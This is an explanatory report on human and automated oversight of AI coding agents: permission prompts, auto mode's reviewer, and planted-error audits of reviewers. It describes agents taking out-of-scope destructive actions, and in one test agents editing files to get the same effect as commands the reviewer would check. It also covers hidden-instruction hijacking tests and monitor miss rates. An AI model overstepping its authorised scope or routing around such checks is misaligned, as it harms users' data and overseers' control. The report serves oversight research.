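Before the simulated day began, the remaining 35 of Yan's 113 participants set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Each rule let the assistant act freely, required it to ask, or forbade the action. This group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points), although Yan had expected such rules to give people stronger control.

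People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so those decisions came back to them as prompts, and they approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The "never" rules stopped 31 overreaching actions, but they also stopped 11 actions that the task required.

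It is unclear why this group approved so much. They weren't asked about actions they had banned outright, which were the ones they objected to most, but this can't explain the 20-point gap because it counts banned actions as blocked. Perhaps they felt they had already dealt with the risk when they set the rules. Yan later added some people to this group without random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger (25 points) among the 94 people who took part before that.

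All of the assistant's attempts to read private information went beyond the task, so "never" would not have blocked anything these participants needed for it. They couldn't have known this in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask", which looks cautious but is so only if the person is likely to refuse when the prompt appears.

The rules also saved little effort. They cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the total time, including setting the rules, was 129 seconds with the rules and 142 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The saving would grow over many days, because people set the rules only once.

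### How much does the software miss?

Anthropic's comparison with the testers used clearly dangerous commands. The company also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model rated how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions.

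The two groups may have differed in other ways. Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic had warned them not to replace careful review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode. People may therefore have used manual approval more often for work where mistakes do serious damage. Anthropic also doesn't report how many sessions in each mode its systems flagged. If they flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often, the rate of serious harm across all sessions would be the same in both modes.

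Anthropic, which sells the product, reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. In an earlier engineering article, it was more cautious, calling auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

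Anthropic also arranged tests by two outside companies. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in content they read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But with the permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Willison wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved the problem.

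The independent tests are much less favourable, partly because they are designed to be hard. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks with clear goals but unclear limits, such as cleaning up old files without saying whose. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. The automated reviewer doesn't check edits inside the project, which made up 37% of all the actions that changed something. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70% of those that went too far. The researchers say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were so different.

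*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer versions of three products on the same tasks. The automated reviewers approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the limit that the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so a stranger with the same information couldn't have known about it either.

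The researchers then added one sentence to each request to state its limits, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to a particular user and project. They had the automated reviewers judge the same actions again, with and without this sentence.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
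|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(Claude Code's first figure differs from the 54% above because the model's decisions vary from run to run, and there were only 24 such actions.)

Even when the limits are clear, a command that runs a script can hide its effects from software as well as from people. For *Shall We Approve?* (2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool that the user asked the agent to run. With auto mode, 63% of the tasks ended in harm. This fell to 7% when they replaced auto mode's automated reviewer with their own system, which first runs each command in an isolated environment and examines the effects. They used other companies' AI models for both the agent and auto mode's reviewer, so the 63% isn't the rate Anthropic's customers would experience.

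None of these independent tests asked people to judge the same actions. A developer knows whose files she meant and the software may not, but that only helps if she reads the prompt.

### Which questions are worth asking?

Asking users about limits at the start may be more useful than prompting them many times later. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each product with the limits stated, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action. However, those limits were complete because they came from the benchmark's answer key. Real users would forget some, and nobody has measured how often an agent would need to interrupt them to ask about the missing ones.

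Approving a plan also replaces many small questions with one larger one, and Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. They lose little by rejecting a plan, because the agent hasn't changed anything yet and one of the options is to keep planning. But another option approves the plan and switches on auto mode, so the user may not look again until the work is finished. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study which found that involving people in planning did not lead them to trust an agent appropriately. Users also can't tell from a plan what mistakes the agent will make later. In the aquarium task that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used, someone could have read a sensible plan to look up the prices without learning that the agent would guess one of them.

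Another option is to have the agent work on a staged copy, so that a person can review all the changes together. YoloFS, a system built by Zhong and colleagues, does this for files. The person sees what changed instead of a series of commands, and nothing becomes permanent until she accepts it. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested YoloFS without a human reviewer, so their results don't show how well people would review the batch. The agent had to notice and undo its own damage, and 35% of the tasks with hidden harm still ended badly. A batch review comes too late for anything that has already left the computer, such as an email or a leaked password.

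This is a reason to sort actions by whether they can be undone, and to ask people to approve only the ones that can't. Anthropic classified 0.8% of agent actions as irreversible. At that rate, a person would get 8 prompts for every 1,000 actions. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

It is hard to tell which actions are reversible. Auto mode treats edits inside the project as safe to check later, but in Ji and colleagues' test, agents sometimes edited files to get the same effect as a command that the automated reviewer would have checked. Codex's reviewer made a different mistake. When the limits were stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. For 15 of the 16, its reasons included that the action was reversible, small or limited in scope, but a user may still have forbidden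 an action that is easy to undo.

### Does complacency move to the software?

People who stop answering prompts may come to trust the automated reviewer as uncritically as they trusted the agent. In the 1993 flight simulation, people became complacent when they had other work to do and the automation was steady. Auto mode combines both conditions. Anthropic reports that its block rate stays the same however long a session lasts, which is good for safety but may make the reviewer easy to forget. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so people have fewer occasions to look. Many users never chose auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the built-in default on every plan.

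People may not notice that they have lost protection. In Yan's experiment, the participants who wrote their own rules blocked much less than the others but felt about as much in control.

However, no study has measured whether people review an agent's work less carefully once software checks its actions. People may already have little attention to lose at the prompts, since the testers' decisions added only 0.6 percentage points to auto mode's catch rate. They could also spend the time they save on reviewing the finished work, though nobody has shown that they do.

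Complacency does more harm when the software misses more. Suppose that a later review catches 39% of whatever gets through, the rate at which people fixed silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. If people caught clearly dangerous actions at the prompts as often as the testers did, 53% of those actions would get past both checks. With auto mode, 7% would, or 11% if people stopped reviewing altogether, which is still better protection than the prompts and a later review gave them. But if the software misses 54% of bad actions, as Claude Code did when the limits were unclear, a later review would reduce the share that gets through to 33%, so giving it up would do much more harm. In either case, a later review wouldn't help with a deletion that has no backup.

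Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. To follow this advice, a developer has to realise that a change is high-stakes before the agent makes it. The developer at the insurance company had only asked for working tests, so she would have had no reason to switch auto mode off.

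## Which working practices keep reviewers attentive?

Good experimental evidence supports letting people see a machine fail for themselves, but researchers followed the effect for two hours at most. In an experiment with phone permissions, changing how warnings looked slowed habituation over three weeks. Most of the evidence for these and other practices comes from older kinds of automation, and the evidence from AI agents is only suggestive.

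| Practice | Tested with | Result | How long researchers followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiencing a failure | Simulated life-support system, with hints from coding agents | Fewer errors of the same kind | Up to 2 hours |
| Returning to manual work | Flight simulation | Mixed | About 40 minutes |
| Accountability | Flight simulation, AI-written text | Mixed | One session |
| Judging before seeing the machine's advice | AI advice about food, with hints from a simulated assistant | Less over-reliance, but users disliked it | One session |
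| Changing the look of warnings | App permissions on phones | Slower habituation | 3 weeks |
| Breaks | Watching for rare signals | Detection recovers | Hours |
| Rotating code reviewers, auditing approval streaks | Only proposed | Unknown | None |

### Seeing the machine fail

Telling people that a machine can be wrong does little on its own. Skitka, in *Automation*, describes a flight simulation in which an aid announced events and recommended what to do about them. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. The aid contradicted the gauges six times, and the students followed it in an average of 3.9 of those cases. They did so even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that its recommendations were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

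In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) tested whether experience works better than a warning. They trained 88 engineering students to find faults by hand in a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, then gave them an aid that diagnosed faults and carried out the repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis. They told all the students that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check it. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. All the students then saw it diagnose either 5 or 20 faults correctly before it got the last one wrong.

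Of the 44 students who had never seen the diagnostic aid fail, nine (20%) accepted its wrong final diagnosis, compared with two (5%) of the 44 who had seen it fail. Only 11 people made the mistake, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Seeing 20 correct diagnoses rather than 5 made no clear difference, which is weak evidence against the idea that each success makes people more careless.

Among those who worked with the aid for two hours, students who had seen the early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and the others opened 92%. The first group's trust in the aid partly recovered, but the gap did not shrink, so they seem to have kept checking even as they began to trust it again. They did not take significantly longer to decide. The result may not carry over to companies, because these students had spent hours practising the checks and even the less careful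 group skipped very few of them.

Five of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. Four of those five couldn't report afterwards what the readings had shown. So a tool that forces developers to open a diff before approving it may not get them to think about it.

Experiencing a failure also seems to make people more alert only to that kind of failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used a similar simulation with 24 students, one of whom they excluded for ignoring instructions. All of them heard that the aid might fail, but for half of them it also missed two of the ten faults during an hour of training. In the 100 minutes of work that followed, 80% of the students who had only been warned missed the first fault that the aid failed to announce, compared with 18% of those who had experienced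 failures. But when the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, about three-quarters of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups.

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the opposite pattern. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of each of the aid's main functions. For a coding agent, this could mean one exercise where it deletes something it shouldn't, another where its code passes the tests but is wrong, and a third where its summary leaves out a failure.

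By the second missed alarm, the students who had only been warned did almost as well as the others (22% missed it, against 18%). They had apparently learned almost as much from a single failure on the job as the others had from training. The main benefit of training may therefore be that the first failure happens where it does no harm. The insurance developer could have learned to open directories before deleting them by losing a worthless folder in an exercise, rather than last quarter's claims data. Training matters more if failures at work tend to stay hidden, because people can't learn from a failure they never discover.

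The closest evidence on coding agents comes from Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, in which participants fixed more silent defects after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. But a single success may have been enough to undo the effect of a visible failure, while the life-support students stayed careful for much longer. This may be because automatic checks caught the visible failure in the coding experiment, so people may have learned to expect a warning. A training exercise should probably use a failure that only the person's own checking would reveal.

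### Doing some of the work by hand

People may monitor an automated system better after briefly doing its task themselves. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used a flight simulation much like the one from 1993, with an automated routine monitoring the engines. All participants caught few of the routine's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes before handing the job back, and they caught significantly more failures in the remaining 40 minutes.

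In one version, everyone in the group did the ten minutes of manual work. In another, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did it, and this worked as well. The selective version would save a company time only if the company could tell whose monitoring was poor, for example by planting errors.

Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, got a less encouraging result from shorter, more frequent spells of manual work. In each of four sessions, half of the 54 students took over for five minutes after roughly 20 minutes of automation. They caught more malfunctions while working by hand, but the improvement disappeared when the automation came back. Five minutes may be too short, and the experiment had only nine people in each combination of conditions, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

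Manual work takes time, about 11% of the session in the 1996 experiment and 20% in Jones's, and it means giving up the machine's help. In the simulation Skitka describes, students without the aid almost never missed the six events it failed to announce, while students with it missed 2.4 of them on average. But over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to 89 and those without it to 84. A company that switches off its agents to keep its reviewers attentive will get worse results on some of the work.

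Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee agents regularly do the underlying work without AI. They want to preserve skill rather than revive attention, which was the aim in the simulator studies. Ten minutes of monitoring gauges might restore someone's attention, but a programmer would need to practice far longer to keep her skills. Half a day of writing code by hand might also teach her things that help with later reviews, such as what the company keeps in "old_exports". Mitchell and colleagues don't test how much practice is enough, and neither simulator study covered more than a few sessions.

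### Having to answer for the result

People may check more carefully if they expect to justify their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that participants in a simulated flight task were less prone to automation bias if they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

The effect was harder to find among professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline-type pilots fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Holding some of the pilots accountable made no significant difference to their performance, perhaps because professional pilots already feel responsible for the flight. Their performance was, however, related to how accountable they said they felt. But pilots who feel more accountable may also be more careful in general, so a manager might not get the same behaviour by announcing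 a policy.

*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments on AI-written text with 1,370 people, including 160 service employees. In one, participants imagined working for a marketing agency and reviewed AI-written social media posts for a clothing shop. The posts had to give the right opening hours, collection service and free-shipping offer. Some participants read that they were responsible for checking everything thoroughly and that their manager would review the posts they submitted.

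People with less accountability were more complacent and more likely to accept output that contained errors. This difference was larger when the work was complex and the workload heavy. In another experiment, complacent people were even less willing to check the AI's output when they shared the task with colleagues. A company that relies on both the developer and a second reviewer should therefore specify what each person is responsible for checking.

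The participants were acting out a scenario, and some of the experiments measured how willing people were to check, which is easy to overstate, rather than how many errors they caught. None of the scenarios lasted long enough for participants to discover that their manager never reads the justifications, which is when the effect would be most likely to wear off.

Le and Kunz also compared accountability for following a process with accountability for the result. Complacency was less likely to lead people to accept errors when they had to answer for the result. Le and Kunz suggest that people who answer only for the process can mistake completing the steps for careful evaluation. Many companies' rules for agents hold people accountable for the process. If a rule requires someone to approve each pull request, a reviewer can satisfy it without finding a single fault.

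When bad actions are rare, holding reviewers accountable for results doesn't reliably distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones, because a careless reviewer can go months without a bad outcome while a careful one gets unlucky. If the company punishes missed faults but not needless refusals, reviewers also have a reason to refuse anything unfamiliar. These experiments give no reason to think that accountability for results can improve the catch rate without causing more false alarms.

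Accountability may help keep reviewers attentive over time. In Sanmark and colleagues' study of Swedish clinicians, managers could see how often staff edited AI-drafted notes, and editing hardly declined. But the software also enforced a review period, which could explain this too.

### Deciding before the machine does

People should be harder to mislead with AI advice if they have already reached their own answer. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 people who received AI advice on making meals healthier. In one design, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change it. In the others, they had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation.

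People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. This is a problem for companies that sell agents, because customers can switch to a product that interrupts them less, and for employers, because staff who dislike a step will look for ways around it. The experiment was too short to show whether people get used to the extra effort or start typing a careless first answer to get to the advice.

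Mitchell and colleagues propose applying the method to agents by having people record their own view or decision before they see the agent's recommendation. Doing this for every permission prompt could take more time than the action justifies, so it makes more sense once per task. Before starting the agent, the insurance developer could list what she expects it to change: the tests and the file that calculates premiums. A request to delete "old_exports" would then conflict with her own list. An automated reviewer could also use the list to check what the agent may touch.

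Participants in Yan's experiment often approved actions they had earlier said they didn't want, which is a reason for caution. They had stated general preferences rather than judged each request, so the experiment doesn't directly test the method. Still, writing something down in advance seems to help only if the person remembers it when the prompt appears or the software shows it to her again.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose interrupting people at high-stakes moments with a question, such as which assumption an approval depends on. A good question could make someone notice that she is relying on the agent's description of the directory. But if the same question appears every day, she will probably learn to give a stock answer.

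### Changing the prompts and changing the people

Vance and colleagues varied the look of app-permission warnings in a three-week experiment, which provides better evidence on lasting effects than any of the studies above. Varying the look of warnings also takes little effort from the reviewer, because the software does it.

Varying the design of prompts may not transfer well to agents. A developer who answers dozens of prompts a day learns where the command appears in the box, and a new layout would slow her down each time. Most of the attention she regained would go to harmless requests. An agent could change only the prompts for actions that can't be undone, but this needs software that can recognise such actions, and even then the unusual design would become familiar if it appeared often. Three weeks is also short compared with the months or years that people will spend with agents.

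Breaks address a different cause of inattention, the vigilance decrement, which eases after a rest. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and shifts for people who oversee agents. They point out that, unlike practices that rely on good judgement, scheduled breaks happen even if a reviewer doesn't notice that she is tired.

At best, a break lets people check as well as they do when they are fresh. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even if fatigue caused the whole decline and a break fully reversed it, about five in six dangerous commands would still get through. Still, a developer loses nothing by taking a break if the agent waits for her answer. If it keeps working, she returns to a longer list of things to review.

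Rotation could mean moving one person between kinds of work or passing the same work between people. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. The return-to-manual experiments give this some indirect support. Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of agents' pull requests. They don't test this, but the work in their data was unevenly spread, with 52 of the 400 reviewers having done 50 or more reviews.

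Rotating reviewers helps if it takes work away from the most habituated people, or if time away from agents makes them alert again. It doesn't reduce the total amount of reviewing. If ten people share 1,000 reviews equally, each does 100, whether they alternate daily or monthly. Rotation could do harm if the new reviewer doesn't know the code. Dissanayake and colleagues found that many people missed defects because they checked the wrong thing, and a reviewer new to a project seems more likely to do that.

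Yu and colleagues also propose auditing streaks, so that a second person inspects the work when a reviewer has approved many pull requests in a row. This too is untested, and its usefulness would depend on how often people normally approve. In the later half of their reviews, the GitHub reviewers approved 36.8% of the time. If each decision were independent, someone with that approval rate would approve the next ten pull requests in a row about once in 22,000 tries:

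0.368^10 ≈ 0.000045

A run of ten approvals would therefore stand out, although an easy batch of work could also produce one. Only five of the 400 reviewers had approved every agent-written pull request they reviewed. People approve 97% of permission prompts, so a set of 50 answers would all be approvals about 22% of the time. An audit of streaks there would mostly flag people behaving normally. A reviewer who knew about the audit could also end a streak by objecting to something trivial.

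### Who pays for the extra attention?

Most of these practices cost working time, and output targets make that time hard to find. Suppose a reviewer at the insurance company has to get through 40 pull requests a week and spends half an hour on each, or 20 hours in total. The company then asks her to spend five minutes per pull request writing down what she expects before she opens it, and half a day a week coding without an agent. These add up to more than seven hours. If her target and the 20 hours stay the same, the time has to come out of her reading:

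(20 hours − 7 hours 20 minutes) ÷ 40 = 19 minutes per pull request

Practices meant to make the reviewer more careful would cut her reading time by a third. To keep her half-hour of reading, the company would have to lower the target to about 27 pull requests or give her more hours.

Mitchell and colleagues therefore say employers should remove targets that discourage scrutiny and reward good oversight. They also recommend that the person who oversees an agent shouldn't benefit from approving its output. Companies can arrange this for pull requests by assigning a reviewer from another team. This is much harder for permission prompts, because the developer who answers them is usually the one who wants the task finished.

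Practices differ in who has to do the extra work. Accountability is the easiest for a company to introduce, since it can announce a policy and leave reviewers to find the time. In Le and Kunz's experiments, low accountability did more damage when workloads were heavy, but making an overworked reviewer answerable for the result only changes who gets blamed if she still has no time to check.

Employers pay for the hours reviewers spend on breaks, practice without AI and training with failures. Vendors have to develop better prompts, and may lose some customers who find them annoying. The benefits often go to somebody else, such as the customer whose claim isn't lost or the colleague who doesn't have to restore a database at night. The reviewer's own record may show only that she approved fewer pull requests than a colleague.

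## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers are still looking?

An organisation can check most directly by planting known errors in the work and counting how many the reviewers catch. It can more easily use figures it already has, such as approval rates and review times, but those also change when the agent gets better or worse. Airports have long tested baggage screeners with fictional threats. Their records suggest that planted errors measure detection fairly well, but not that planting them keeps people attentive.

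### What ordinary records can show

| Measure | Possible sign of less checking | What could make it mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | It rises | The agent improved, or bad actions are too rare to affect it |
| Time per review | It falls, or stays flat as the work gets harder | Reviewers got quicker with practice, or left a window open |
| Requests for more evidence | They stop, even for risky actions | The first screen shows enough, or people open files without reading them |
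| Confidence | None that is reliable | People who miss defects feel almost as sure as people who catch them |
| Later defects | They increase | The agent changed, or nobody has found the defects yet |
| Planted errors | Reviewers catch fewer | The plants are too easy, too few or too familiar |

Mitchell and colleagues suggest combining some of these signals. They would worry if reviews got shorter while the approval rate stayed the same, or if people spent no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones. The second comparison is more useful than an average time, because a developer who takes four seconds over both a test run and a deletion is probably not reading the deletion. Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise. Their ideas are plausible, but they don't test them.

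Counting activity can mislead an organisation, because software that treats keystrokes as a sign of work would record careful reading as idleness. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 62% of the task not typing when they fixed a silent defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. Typing speed and how far they moved the cursor made no difference.

Asking people how thoroughly they checked works slightly better than asking how confident they are. Participants rated themselves more thorough on tasks where they spent longer than usual. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings were not noticeably more thorough than others. A company could use such ratings to track one person's checking over time, but not to rank its staff.

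Defects that turn up after approval matter most to the company, but their number depends on the agent as well as the reviewer. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors a month and its reviewers catch 60% of them, so 40 get through. If a new version makes only 50 errors but reviewers catch just 20% of them, 40 still get through, and the defect count doesn't show that the catch rate has fallen by two-thirds. A second person re-examining a random sample of approved work would find some defects sooner, but only those they recognise.

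Planted errors avoid this problem because the company knows how many there are. It can also keep their difficulty the same when the agent changes.

### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

Baggage screeners search for weapons that almost never appear. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. This usually happens in 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener suspects a threat, she presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the software inserted it. If it did, she has to examine the bag again without the fictional item; otherwise, staff search the bag. The software also records every fictional threat she misses.

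*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests. In these tests, people working for the airport tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners, who found the item 79% of the time.

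People who caught more fictional threats also did better in the covert tests. Someone whose catch rate was one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. This is good evidence that the fictional threats measure something relevant, although an earlier team found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

However, the scores overstate how well screeners perform. Screeners caught a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real items in the covert tests. To find out why, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 83 professional screeners images from an airport's own system. Some fictional threats looked artificial, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. These were easier to spot, but they raised the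 overall catch rate by only about one percentage point.

The choice of bag mattered much more. The catch rate was about 10 percentage points lower without the images of uncluttered bags. The software often puts its threats in these bags, but a terrorist would probably choose a cluttered one.

### Does it keep screeners attentive?

Airports hope that fictional threats will also improve detection, by making threats less rare and giving screeners regular feedback. Neither of these studies tested this, because neither compared these screeners with others who saw no fictional threats.

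CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a field study in which screeners' detection of fictional threats fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. So the fictional threats didn't prevent a decline, though it might have been steeper without them.

People miss fewer targets of a kind they see more often, according to research on rare targets, so showing screeners a gun in one bag in a hundred could make them better at finding guns. It might not help them find a kind of bomb they are never shown. Even at that rate, threats would be rare enough for screeners to miss many of them.

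At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners caught more fictional threats as the years went by. Training, experience or better hiring could explain this, but so could familiarity with the images. The average screener saw 345 fictional threats every six months, or about 2,800 in four years. The images came from two collections of about 1,000 each, and each threat item appeared in four images, from different angles. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year, but long-serving screeners must have seen many of them more than once.

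Buser and colleagues also warn that a screener who expects only fictional threats may conclude that a bag is safe when the message shows that the software added nothing. They recommend continuing covert tests with real items, partly because these remind screeners that a threat can be real.

### Planting errors in an agent's work

A planted action must never be able to run, whatever the reviewer answers. Anthropic ensured this in its experiment by changing only the text of the prompt. A company that wanted to do the same during everyday work would need several safeguards:

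- **Nothing behind the button.** Clicking "approve" on a planted command must not send that command anywhere. If the testing software crashes, the command must still have no way to run.
- **No lasting permission.** If the reviewer clicks "don't ask again", this must not create an allow-rule for real commands. The agent shouldn't see her answer either, or it may take the approval as permission to delete things later.
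- **An immediate explanation.** Once she has answered, a message should reveal the test and show her the agent's real request. Otherwise she might shut the agent down or spend an hour investigating.
- **A separate copy for code.** A planted defect in a pull request should sit in a copy that nobody can merge into the product. The reviewer should then check the real change, because she may have stopped reading when she found the plant.

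The planted requests also have to be fair. At the insurance company, a request to delete "old_exports" would be a reasonable test if the developer could open the directory and see claims data in it. If she couldn't, her failure to catch the problem would show that the prompt was poor rather than that she was careless.

On the other hand, a planted command to erase the whole disk is easy to spot. A reviewer could catch every such command and still approve a harmful deletion that comes with a plausible explanation. The company should therefore vary the kinds of error as well as their difficulty, especially since experience with one kind of failure didn't carry over to another in the life-support experiments. It should also place the errors at random points in a session, so that it can compare how well reviewers catch them at the start and at the end.

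Reviewing prompts and pull requests is only part of the protection against harmful actions by agents. The closest equivalent of a covert test would be to let an agent attempt one in an isolated copy of the company's systems and see whether the automated reviewer, the person at the prompt or a later review stops it.

### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose the insurance company expects a careful reviewer to catch half of its planted errors. It wants to identify anyone whose catch rate has fallen to 13.6%, the rate of Anthropic's testers. It gives each reviewer 20 planted errors and flags those who catch five or fewer. If *c* is a reviewer's true catch rate and her answers are independent, the chance that the company flags her is

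P(5 or fewer) = Σ C(20, *k*) × *c*^*k* × (1 − *c*)^(20 − *k*), for *k* = 0 to 5

Here C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 20 errors she catches. The result is about 2% for the careful reviewer and about 95% for the inattentive one. With only ten planted errors, no threshold separates the two reviewers as well.

| Planted errors | Flagged if she catches | Chance of flagging a careful reviewer (50%) | Chance of flagging an inattentive reviewer (13.6%) |
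|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 or fewer | 2.1% | 95.5% |
| 10 | 1 or fewer | 1.1% | 59.7% |
| 10 | 2 or fewer | 5.5% | 85.5% |
| 10 | 3 or fewer | 17.2% | 96.4% |

An organisation that tests reviewers with ten errors misses four in ten of the inattentive ones if it sets a strict threshold for flagging them, and wrongly flags about one careful reviewer in six if it sets a generous one.

Even a test with 20 errors will reveal only a large drop. A reviewer whose catch rate has slipped from 50% to 35% would catch five or fewer only about a quarter of the time. Repeating the test also leads to more false accusations. If the company tests everyone four times a year, it will wrongly flag about 8% of its careful reviewers at least once.

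Ranking people who are all fairly good takes many more planted items. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. They needed to plant about 100 fictional threats per person to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they cite recommendations of at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. In the last six months of their data, reaching 0.9 would have taken 728 fictional threats per person, more than any screener saw.

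Collecting 20 results also takes time. If a developer answers 100 prompts a day and one in 50 is planted, it takes ten working days. If a reviewer checks 40 pull requests a week and one in 20 contains a planted defect, it takes ten weeks. If an automated reviewer handles most actions and the developer sees only eight prompts a day, it takes 50 working days, even with one in 20 planted.

Pooling reviewers' results makes this easier. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends aggregating data to get a large enough sample. Ten reviewers with 20 planted test cases each provide 200 results. If the team catches around half of them, that is enough to estimate its catch rate to within about seven percentage points. The company could then judge whether its oversight is working, but not which reviewer needs help.

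### Scores that change behaviour

Mitchell and colleagues point out that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers can reuse the data for other purposes. A company might plant errors to decide when people need a break, and later use the same scores to choose whom to dismiss. At airports, EU rules already require extra training for screeners whose scores on such tests fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their results.

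Mitchell and colleagues also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to improve their score on it. If the company sets a minimum time per review, reviewers can leave the window open while they answer email, and if it counts requests for evidence, they can open files they don't read.

Catching planted errors is harder to fake, but reviewers can learn what the errors look like or warn one another about them. Reviewers can also catch planted errors by refusing anything unfamiliar, so the company has to count refusals of harmless actions too. Buser and colleagues couldn't count mistaken rejections by individual screeners, because the airport's system recorded only the total number of rejected bags without a fictional threat. Many of those bags broke minor rules, for example on liquids, so rejecting them was correct.

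Planted errors are harder to memorise if the company replaces them often. Keeping only team totals gives individuals less reason to game the test and managers less data to misuse. However, it prevents the company from offering a struggling reviewer a break or training, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. The company can still tell its staff that some errors are planted. The airport's screeners knew that the software was monitoring them, and their results still predicted how they did in the covert tests.

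### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. An ordinary coding agent is probably not in this category, but an agent that ranks job applicants could be.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

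- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene or stop it safely.

Organisations that use these systems also have a duty to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support, according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024).

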